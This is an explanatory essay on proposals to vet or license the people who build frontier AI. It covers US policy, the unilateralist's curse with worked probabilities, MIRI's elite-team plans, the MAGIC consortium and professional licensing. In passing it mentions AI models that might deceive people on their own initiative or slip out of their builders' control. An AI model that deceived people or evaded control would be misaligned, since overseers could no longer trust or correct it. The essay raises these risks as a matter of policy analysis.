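# Vetting the people who build advanced AI: proposals, precedents and objections

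## What vetting AI researchers would mean, and the argument for it

Vetting is any check that a person has to pass before doing certain work. Hospitals vet surgeons, airlines vet pilots, and governments vet officials who handle secrets. Some writers want the same for people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They think nobody should contribute to such a system until others have collectively judged that person fit. One proposal would reserve the work for a small chosen group, while another would license AI developers the way doctors are licensed.

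At present, the employer mostly makes the judgement. A laboratory interviews a candidate, perhaps checks references, and decides. A candidate it rejects can apply to other laboratories and needs only one to accept. Under collective vetting, a profession, a community or a public body would make the judgement, and its refusal would bind every employer. A single company's background check, however strict, is not collective vetting, because it doesn't bind other employers.

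Such a body could use one of three instruments, which people often confuse in public debate. A licence for individuals is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. Certification is a recognised proof of competence that the law does not require, so employers can still hire people without it. A clearance is a government's permission for a named person to have access to secret or sensitive material. People who fail to get one may in principle go on working in their field without that material, but in AI this could be hard. The most sensitive thing a laboratory owns is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. If a government classified the weights of every frontier system, a researcher without a clearance would have little frontier work left to do.

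Vetting aims to establish fitness, which covers competence, character and loyalty. A brilliant, scrupulous engineer can still pass designs to a foreign government out of conviction. A loyal colleague may hide a bad test result to protect a launch date, and an honest, loyal beginner may not understand that an experiment is dangerous. An examination or a body of past work shows competence fairly directly, but examiners have to judge character from past conduct and former colleagues' reports. Disloyalty leaves very little to observe before the betrayal, and examiners who look for it are tempted to rely on stand-ins such as nationality, family ties or political associations. A test of one quality reveals little about the other two, so a proposal to vet AI researchers has to state which of them it would test.

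### People, companies and models

Most of the debate about "licensing AI" in the United States has been about companies and models. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a future AI law. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence from it. To qualify, they would have to meet requirements for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework's only provision about individuals calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for personnel. The stated aim of these rules is to prevent regulatory capture and the revolving door, so they cover the regulator's own staff and not the engineers who build AI.

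*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted. In commenting on the framework, analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote of licensing "AI software" in one sentence and of licensing firms in the next. The same two senators later introduced a bill that focused on the software. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment.

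Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identified three stages at which a government could require a company to hold a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith warned that control at deployment alone would come too late if a rival state had already stolen the model from a badly secured computing cluster. The possible licence conditions he listed included controls on access to the model and insider threat programmes, which guard against theft, leaks or sabotage by people with authorised access. These conditions are the closest that company licensing comes to vetting people, but the company would still choose whom to trust, and the regulator would check only that it had a procedure for choosing.

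It is also unclear who could do the vetting. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) quoted Anna Lenhart, who once led an AI ethics initiative at IBM. She welcomed the senators' framework but doubted that one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee everything from self-driving cars to housing. A panel that judged researchers would have a narrower task, but recruiting its members would be more awkward. As Smith observed, expertise in machine learning is found in industry and universities and is scarce in the federal government. Many of the people able to assess a frontier researcher would therefore be that researcher's colleagues or competitors.

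Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is about AI models throughout. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Another clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

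That clause states only that the order does not create a power to require licences, and it does not stop Congress from creating one. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review described it more broadly, as an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence anyway without authority from an existing or new statute. On any of these readings, the clause concerns permission to build or release a model, and the order contains no test of the people who work on it.

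By the beginning of August 2026, officials had finished the review framework that the order called for, but they kept it confidential. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that they told a handful of technology firms they would not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of reviews or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right had asked for publication and that open-source developers had largely been absent from the preview. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered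 as an unknown.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reported that the framework limits company employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review, citing Axios, which relied on three unnamed sources. If this second-hand account is right, the limit applies to employees as a group, and nobody assesses whether any particular employee is fit.

Critics regard the review as, in effect, a licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), came with a directive to suspend access by any foreign national. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's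 request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that openly opposes the administration, infers that the treatment of Anthropic frightened OpenAI into complying, but does not document this. But Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke to Semafor of a "de facto licensing regime", and the events do show that government approval of a model had come to matter for its release.

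The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 places its duties on companies, and each company still chooses its own researchers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls on models, an internal team to check that they work, and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines agreed on 3 December, which are the end of 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

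### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the main theoretical argument against leaving that choice to each company. It considers a group of agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can alone take a step that affects everyone. Each agent acts if she believes the step will do more good than harm, but their estimates differ. When the step is actually harmful, most of the group may see this and hold back, but the member who most overestimates its value goes ahead. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

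The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because every other participant thought the item was worth less.

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, N agents each estimate the value V* of an initiative. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent draws from one distribution, F. Suppose that V* is negative. An agent wrongly takes it for positive when her error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The probability that at least one of the N agents makes this mistake is then

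P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single agent acts by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about one half with four agents and 82% with ten, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. The agents in the model are not greedy, and their errors are not biased towards optimism or pessimism, so better motives would not remove the effect. The effect also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a good initiative, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. The most pessimistic member then decides, and too few good initiatives go ahead.

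Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The first is to share data and reasoning. This may end the disagreement, but often it doesn't, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. The second is for each agent to correct her own estimate by asking what the initiative is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group. In their worked example, where values and errors are both normally distributed, two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on one above 1. They doubt that real people can do this kind of calculation.

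The third way is to keep one's opinion but defer in action, as in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest member decides would lift the curse, because then only one person's error counts. A majority vote does better, since it follows the median estimate and ignores outliers. People can also defer through an institution. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could resolve the safety concerns jointly, and the suspension held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. Collective vetting would be deference of this kind, because an employer who thought a candidate excellent would still have to accept the panel's verdict.

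Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. The people able to take the step are usually easy to identify, but a vote among them excludes those who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. Similarly, a panel of frontier AI researchers would exclude everyone who stayed out of the field because it seemed too dangerous. A wider electorate of everyone the decision affects would include these people but would know less about the work.

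They also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would have stayed silent if he had imagined a vote among the others with access to the documents. They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that Ellsberg might have won the vote if he had imagined a wider electorate. They add that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so much that the curse happened to push them towards the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats the concession about history as the more telling part of the paper. Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, makes the narrower complaint that people wrongly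 think the curse affects every agent, including rational ones.

The Ellsberg case is relevant to vetting because a panel may give a low loyalty rating to the very employee who would one day alert the public to a dangerous system. Whether it does depends on whether the panel takes loyalty to mean loyalty to the employer, the state or the public.

### Twenty employers and one panel

The model also applies to recruitment if the "initiative" is hiring a particular person. The following illustration uses invented error rates.

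If an unfit candidate applies to 20 employers, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting them, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The candidate therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one offer, even though each employer catches 95% of unfit applicants. The chance is lower with fewer employers. The Center for American Progress names eight companies that develop frontier models, and with eight the chance falls to about 34%.

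Now let a panel of five judges decide once, by majority, for all employers, each judge having the same 5% error rate. The unfit candidate gets through only if at least three judges err together:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1%. Most of the improvement has nothing to do with voting. A single judge who decided for everybody would already bring the figure down from 64% to 5%, because the candidate would get one attempt instead of 20. The majority rule does the rest.

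The panel of five would shut some fit candidates out of the field. Suppose that each employer or judge wrongly refuses a fit person 30% of the time. The chance that 20 separate employers all refuse the same fit person is about 3 in 100 billion. The panel refuses about 16% of fit candidates, and they have no other employer to apply to. These wrongly rejected people are the system's false positives.

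| Who decides | An unfit candidate gets in | A fit candidate is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate employers, any of which may hire | 64% | almost never |
| One judge for all employers | 5% | 30% |
| Majority of five judges | 0.1% | 16% |
| Five judges, each with a veto | less than 1 in a million | 83% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse. If any member of a panel can block an appointment, the panel keeps out almost every unfit person but also most fit ones.

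The case for the majority panel depends on how rare unfit candidates are and how much damage one of them does. If 100 of 10,000 applicants were unfit, separate employers would between them let in about 64 of those 100, and the panel would most likely let in none. The panel would also shut out about 1,600 of the 9,900 fit applicants, or roughly 25 for each additional unfit person kept out. Someone who believes one saboteur could cause a catastrophe may accept that ratio. It is harder to justify if most unfit recruits would merely do poor work, especially since employers can supervise new staff and dismiss them, which the example ignores.

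All these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake about a candidate doesn't make another judge more likely to be wrong about the same candidate. Bostrom and colleagues similarly say that majority voting reduces systematic bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Judges who trained in the same departments and read the same files may not err independently. In the extreme case, all five err on the same candidates, and the panel does no better than one judge, admitting 5% of the unfit and refusing 30% of the fit.

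For some candidates, a shared bias makes the vote worse than a single judge, because when each judge is more likely than not to make an error, a majority is even more likely to make it. An unfit candidate who has learned to pass interviews and has a 60% chance of persuading each judge has a 68% chance of persuading the panel. If a feature such as an unusual career or a foreign passport leads each judge to refuse fit candidates 80% of the time, the panel refuses 94% of them. Twenty separate employers with the same prejudice would all turn such a candidate away only about 1% of the time.

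## Proposals for a small chosen group to build general AI

Before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind existed, writers on AI risk proposed something close to the strictest possible vetting, which would allow only one small team to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected such a system to improve its own design until it far surpassed its makers. Its staff wanted a handful of exceptional people to build a reliably benevolent version, which they called "Friendly AI".

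### The seed AI programmers

Around 2002 the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote a recruitment page titled "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". A seed AI is the first version from which a self-improving system would grow. He explained at length that even the best programmers alive might not be good enough. But *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post, quotes a passage from the page about tasks that the project could separate from the deep problems of AI, and that any decent hacker should be able to understand. The plan therefore set a higher threshold for people who would work on the core of the design.

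According to the same blog post, a machine learning researcher thought a crank had written the page, and the blogger at first took the quoted text for a parody. Several readers said later that the page's tone had discouraged them from offering to help, and the institute learned that more than one very able person had never got in touch for fear of not being good enough. The page had wrongly screened these people out before anyone assessed them. A forbidding standard deters self-doubting people first, while overconfident people still apply.

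Ten years after the recruitment page, the institute set out its requirements more systematically. Its 2012 post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* named six main qualities and gave a reason for each. The last column of this table sorts them by the three parts of fitness.

| Quality | Reason given | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence, with mathematical skill at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist | The work would require a lot of new mathematics | Competence |
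| Unusual rationality | To avoid philosophical confusion and help the group hold together | Competence |
| Hard work and determination | The research problem is very difficult | Character |
| Altruism | The fate of humanity may be in the team's hands | Character |
| Trustworthiness | Most of the work concerns AI designs that would be more dangerous in less careful hands | Loyalty |
| Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | A hedge fund or Google might hire members away, with their dangerous knowledge | Loyalty |

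The post conceded that the number of people who met all these criteria might be close to zero, so the institute would have to create some. Since mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to teach, recruiters would start with people who already had it and train them in rationality and AI risk. They would concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, and choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of them. After a three-month trial, the best would join the team. The institute would do all the judging itself. The post did not assume that hosting the team was the right strategy, but argued that finding such people would be useful in any case.

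Intelligence was the only one of the six qualities with a ready measure, success in mathematics contests, and readers argued mostly about that. A medallist from another science olympiad objected that contest winners were not especially altruistic or determined, and that two former teammates had gone into medicine "to make money". A defender replied that, until a research career begins, mathematics contests let through fewer weak candidates than almost any other measure of intelligence. Another reader suggested looking at original research, but someone replied that a student's research often owes much to the supervisor who chose the problem. The post offered no measure of altruism beyond the recruiters' impression and the three-month trial. A trial of that length can show whether someone works hard, but it is a poor guide to how that person will respond years later to a very large offer from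 a hedge fund.

The criteria may also conflict. One commenter argued that a highly rational person would be uncertain about morality and ready to change their mind about whether AI risk was the best thing to work on. Such a candidate would look less altruistic and less committed than a zealot. The commenter would have preferred the more rational candidate, and valued a strong suspicion that every idea has hidden flaws. A recruiter who wanted steadfast believers might well count that suspicion as a weakness.

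The same commenter noticed that the plan seemed to give the team only one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky, alongside mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch his mistakes. If the institute could not find a second such person, that was reason enough not to build the team. This is a serious objection to any small elite, because its members protect against error only where they can check one another. On the question that mattered most, nobody else on this team could have checked that one thinker.

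Doubts about the institute's recruitment continued after it became MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who was assessing MIRI as a possible grant recipient, asked its staff whether their technical work was likely to improve the outcome of AI and whether they were "targeting the right group of people".

### Good people or public rules

The institute relied so heavily on choosing the right people partly because it expected little from governments. It expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be unworkable. It also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI friendly (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*). Bill Hibbard, who worked on AI at the University of Wisconsin, answered that history shows "the danger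 of trusting the good intentions of individuals".

His more original argument was that the owners of the most powerful AI systems will decide what those systems value. A researcher may have the decisive idea, but it will end up in the public domain, or an organisation will buy it, or a government will seize it, as happened with some research on cryptography in the 1970s. The systems will run on computers that cost billions of dollars. Hibbard expected companies that own them to choose profit, and governments to choose political and military power. He therefore wanted an agency to monitor the organisations developing AI and enforce rules on them.

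He also found that the institute's design guidelines did not rigorously define crucial terms. The AI was to respect its "programmers' intentions" and correct what was "mistaken", and Hibbard worried that a wealthy organisation could interpret these words to suit itself. The gap also shows why the institute had to demand so much of its recruits, because a safety rule that relies on the builders' intentions is only as good as the builders.

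Yudkowsky replied by challenging advocates of regulation to propose one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He wrote that none of them had yet done so. Hibbard's *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) reproduces the challenge. Hibbard answered that he was arguing from the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate. He then drafted a rule at the institute's request.

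The challenge was fair, but the institute's own proposal would have failed it, because an inspector could not apply "robustly altruistic" as a standard and a rejected candidate could not contest it. Hibbard has the stronger argument about power, since companies with enormous computing budgets now build the frontier systems. A panel that vetted only the engineers in such a company would miss the executives and directors whose decisions the engineers carry out. If an engineer of good character refused an order, the company could give the work to another approved engineer.

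### One laboratory for the world

A later proposal keeps the small group but puts governments in charge of it. In *Taking control* (2025), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI asked the governments that were to meet at the UK AI Safety Summit of 2023 to found a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only AGI project in the world. He also called it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory.

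Limits on computing power would protect the monopoly. The standard measure is the number of floating point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs while it trains a model. Miotti would set two thresholds:

- Above the higher one, initially 10^24 FLOP, nobody but MAGIC could develop AI.
- Between the lower "danger threshold" and the higher one, a company could proceed if it convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.
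- Below the danger threshold, where most AI development takes place, MAGIC would have no role.

He describes 10^24 FLOP as roughly the scale of ChatGPT, so the ban would have covered the main business of every frontier laboratory. MAGIC would revise the thresholds as better algorithms got more out of the same computing power. It would do research on controlling advanced AI, and maintain a "kill switch" that regulators could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced hardware, and possibly sanctions.

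Miotti presents this as democratic oversight of a technology that a few private companies now control. Development would proceed only when "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it would be safe and beneficial. *Taking control* does not specify how votes would be divided among member states, or who would prevail if the leaders and the experts disagreed. It also makes MAGIC both the sole builder and the body that sets the limit for everybody else. MAGIC would therefore have some reason to keep the limit low even after the danger had passed, because a low limit keeps its rivals small.

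Miotti writes that MAGIC would hire "talented researchers from around the world" and house leading scientists from all the signatory countries. Its security measures would include clearances, closed facilities and an isolated network. *Taking control* describes no further selection procedure, though it cites a separate 2023 proposal for the consortium by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis.

The omission matters because MAGIC would have a monopoly. If it turned a researcher down, she could not legally do the same work anywhere in the signatory states. Its personnel office would therefore decide who may build the most capable AI, which would make it a collective vetting body even if no one had designed it as one.

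The clearances pose a problem for an international laboratory because national governments grant them. An American official might clear an American researcher whom the Chinese members regard as a spy, and vice versa. If each state cleared only its own citizens, the check would establish loyalty to the state, but the laboratory needs loyalty to the common project. If every member state could block any appointment, their vetoes would keep most fit candidates out of MAGIC. Reserving places for every signatory country would also conflict with selection on merit, at least where a country has few specialists.

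For companies between the two thresholds, Miotti proposes a different check, which he calls gating critical experiments. Before running a dangerous experiment, a company would have to show that the risk was acceptable, and government inspectors would verify the evidence. He bases this on nuclear reactor licensing, which requires applicants to show that the risk to nearby residents stays below a set figure.

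This kind of review judges a project, as research review boards at hospitals and universities do for experiments on people. A board asks whether the benefits of a plan justify its risks. It may also ask whether the team is qualified, but it does not normally decide who may belong to the profession, and a scientist whose plan it rejects can submit a better one. Peer oversight of pathogen research partly follows this pattern. Project review is fairer to individuals because the board can give reasons that refer to a written plan. Its weakness is that researchers may not follow the plan once it is approved. Someone who means to leak the design or run an unapproved experiment can still submit an impeccable proposal. Personal vetting is supposed to catch that researcher, but it would miss an honest scientist with a dangerous plan.

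### If nobody knows how to build it safely

Yudkowsky has given up on finding the right team. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares of MIRI, calls for an international halt to work on AI that would surpass human intelligence. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, in the book's online supplement, rejects an exception for a single collaborative institute, which is essentially MAGIC. It argues that an international collaboration of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can, and that in the present state of knowledge "it doesn't matter who's in charge".

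Choosing the team carefully helps only if the known safety methods work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a carefully chosen team would apply a working method correctly 95% of the time, and an ordinary team 50% of the time. If there is a 90% chance that the known methods work, the chosen team builds a safe system about 86% of the time and the ordinary team 45%. If the chance is 10%, the figures fall to 9.5% and 5%. If it is zero, neither team builds a safe system.

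Miotti accepts much of the premise. He gives examples of the evidence a company might have to produce, such as proof that its model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, but adds that experts do not currently know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. MAGIC's researchers would not know how either when they started. He and the MIRI authors also agree that everyone else would have to stop, because a cautious institute would not have the time it needs in a race. They disagree about whether one institute can spend years studying how to control powerful AI without building something it cannot control.

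Selection could still help in two ways that the calculation leaves out. A better team might discover a method that works, which was the Singularity Institute's original hope, or it might recognise that it had no such method and stop. In the pessimistic case, the methods have a 10% chance of working. Suppose that when they don't work, the chosen team recognises this and refuses to build nine times out of ten. The probability of disaster then falls from about 90% to under 10%. When knowledge is poor, the most useful quality to select for is therefore a readiness to give up. The qualities on the 2012 list included determination and an attitude of "shut up and do the impossible", which are close to the opposite.

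The MIRI authors doubt that an institution could keep refusing proposals, because the head of an international laboratory might regard approving research as part of the job. It would take "a rare and brave soul" to reject thousands of proposals over decades while the scientists promised a cure for cancer. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse supports them, since it also applies when one person decides many times instead of many people deciding once. A director with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly approving each dangerous proposal has a 63% chance of approving at least one of the first thousand, if the errors are independent.

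Their historical evidence is weaker. They point out that the operators at Chernobyl had tried to carry out their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt that destroyed the reactor, and that NASA had repeatedly postponed the Challenger launch that killed its crew. They argue that in both cases one more delay would have been too embarrassing. They hold this part of their view less confidently, and admit that they have studied machine intelligence and not bureaucracies. Two cases picked because they ended in disaster cannot show how often officials do call a halt. The biologists who suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974 acted against their own interest, though only for some months.

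One clear advantage of a ban over a chosen group is that it applies to everyone, so nobody has to judge whether a particular researcher is fit. But the MIRI authors want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, so somebody would still have to decide when to build it and who should do it. In the meantime, they suggest investing in the enhancement of adult human intelligence, a more radical version of the Singularity Institute's plan to create the people it could not find.

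### Who selects the selectors

If a panel chooses who builds general AI, someone must also choose the panel. Yudkowsky argued in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that people find it hard to distinguish between levels of ability above their own, which is part of the difficulty. The best physicist in ancient Greece, for example, could hardly have pictured Newton. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason he could not explain to an eager applicant that the man "didn't have a hope". The applicant replied that if a master's degree in chemistry did not prove he was intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find any help.

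If this is right, a panel can recognise candidates below its own level but cannot rank those above it. The officials who appoint the panel will usually know less than its members, so they are even less able to judge candidates. Yudkowsky's own basis for rejecting the chemist was only his confidence that he was at a higher level.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. People can often check work they could not have done, as when a mathematician follows a proof she would never have found. They can also judge people more able than themselves when the results are visible, as when a chess club ranks its strongest players. With general AI, the most important result is whether the finished system is safe, and that may become known only after it is too late to choose other builders. Until then, a panel has to rely on substitutes such as contest medals, publications and colleagues' opinions.

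Some researchers in alignment, the field that works on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, try to make it matter less who is chosen. They accept that a small group may be able to determine the future, and think it should use this power only to remove the immediate danger. They think it should then leave the larger decisions to some process that lets moral views keep developing, without making its own values or even those of present-day humanity permanent. If the group did this well, its members' identity and politics would be unimportant, because they would give the power away.

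The proposal depends heavily on the group's character, because nobody outside the group could force it to keep its promise to step back once it held decisive power. Supporters reply that people capable of solving the technical problem will probably be sane enough to see why they should step back, and that serious researchers already share this aim, but these are claims the candidates make about themselves. Hibbard warned of this in 2003, when he compared the Singularity Institute's attitude to the public with that of movements that claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people. The plan also fails to answer the alchemist objection, since a group can hand over the future only if its system does what it is told.

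The other approach is for builders to seek outside authority before they take a serious risk, from as wide and legitimate a source as circumstances permit. But a large audience can follow only simple principles, so an organisation that tries to answer to "the public" may limit itself to statements no one could misunderstand. A small circle of trusted overseers can examine a decision properly, but if it is too close to the builders it will share their blind spots. One compromise is a small group of overseers who work in public view, so that outsiders can at least assess how they reach their decisions.

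A practical test of a decision is how many people without a stake in the outcome have studied it carefully, and how far they agree. A verdict from ten advisers whom a government has cleared and chosen would do badly on this test, even if all ten were brilliant. A published safety case that researchers in many countries had tried to refute would do better. MAGIC's security rules make this test harder to pass, because every closed facility and clearance that protects a dangerous design also reduces the number of people who can tell whether its builders, or those who chose them, have made a mistake.

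## Proposals to license AI developers as a profession

The Singularity Institute and Miotti each imagined one team that would exclude everyone else. Writers from law, ethics and computer science have instead proposed a licensed profession, like medicine or law, open to anyone who meets a public standard. A professional body assesses people when they apply and again if somebody complains about their work. The second assessment is based on what the person has done, so it can correct a mistake made in the first.

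The mildest proposal is a voluntary oath, which the surgeon Dana Suskind called for in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). Research on ethical codes suggests that an oath alone would probably have little effect. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. It also cites a meta-analysis of codes in many occupations, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Members expelled from a computing association for breaking its rules can keep working, whereas losing a mandatory licence would bar them from the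 profession.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, cites another team's count of at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, and he doubts that these would work as well outside medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no patients, and their companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits.

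The other two differences are in how each field applies and enforces its principles. Hospitals use ethics committees, professional boards and past cases to turn "do no harm" into instructions. AI developers who promise "fairness" have to choose among several meanings of the word, each with sincere supporters. If a doctor ignores the instructions, a board can take away her licence and the patient can sue. Mittelstadt found few comparable sanctions in AI.

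He therefore suggested that AI development may need to become a formal profession. He thought it odd that governments license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. Because AI developers are varied, licensing could begin with those who build high-risk systems or systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He did not say who would grant licences, what applicants would have to show, or what conduct would lead to the loss of a licence. He considered stronger professional sanctions unlikely in the near term.

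His comparison with medicine explains why a licence might help, but it also shows how hard one would be to design. Parliament can create a licensing board by law, but the board's examiners then need to know the right answers. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, observed that scholars who want AI developers to owe special duties to the public hardly agree on what those duties are. For now, Choi would have courts apply strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for a harmful system pays for the damage, however careful they were. As AI becomes an ordinary part of society, he would have courts ask instead whether a developer took reasonable care, provided experts could agree on baseline standards. Where they could not and the work called for discretion, courts would apply the malpractice standard, which compares a professional's conduct with the customary practice of her profession.

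The law professor Chinmayi Sharma draws the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that a young field without agreed standards needs professional institutions because they would push its members to develop them. The history of medicine gives her some support. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients, and respect for their autonomy came much later. But a profession that starts early will enforce some early mistakes, and it may end the careers of people who were right to ignore them. A sensible licensing board would begin with technical rules that few experts dispute, such as not testing a model on its training data, and would wait before examining anyone on fairness.

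### If one developer refuses

Mittelstadt noted that developers who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) used that observation to argue for licensing in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*. Their example is a company whose AI hiring tool turns out to discriminate against minorities, where removing the discrimination may make the tool perform worse.

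1. The company wants profit and has to survive in its market. The developer mainly wants to keep her job, but as a member of society she also wants ethical AI.
2. Ethical work takes time and can reduce performance, and sometimes it means dropping a product altogether. Competition therefore pushes the company to skip it.
3. A developer who objects may meet indifference, or a threat to replace her.
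4. If the company does replace her, somebody else finishes the tool. She has lost her job and the public has gained nothing.
5. Developers can foresee this, so most of them keep quiet, even if nearly all would prefer that nobody built such tools.
6. If one code bound every developer, the replacement would refuse too. The threat would lose its force, and the company would have to change the product.

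They call this a social dilemma: everyone would be better off if all acted in a certain way, but anyone who does so alone is worse off. Companies face one too, because a company that gives up a profitable but harmful product loses ground to rivals that don't. Strümke and colleagues argue that solving the problem among developers would also solve it among companies, since no company could then find staff for the harmful product.

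Strümke and colleagues would bind all developers of medium- and high-risk AI systems to a code of ethics by making a licence mandatory, using the risk categories that the European Commission proposed in 2021. National organisations of developers would keep registers and write the code, and developers could lose their licence for unethical conduct. The state would make the system compulsory but would not decide what the code says. Strümke and colleagues do not describe an examination. They expect that understanding and following the code would replace formal training in the methods of ethics, as they say it does in medicine.

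The sixth step is the weakest, because it needs almost everyone to obey. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company needs one developer and can approach 100 qualified ones, who decide independently. If each has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse, with the company looking for the least scrupulous developer.

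Recruiting a whole team is much harder. With the same 99% refusal rate, the chance of finding five willing people among the 100 is only about 0.3%, but at a 90% refusal rate it is about 98%. A code can therefore stop work that needs a team, provided it turns widespread reluctance into almost universal refusal. It does little to stop a project that one or two people can finish. It also fails if the company can recruit in a country where the code doesn't apply. Strümke and colleagues admit that AI has no body comparable to the World Medical Association, whose declarations guide doctors' codes in many countries.

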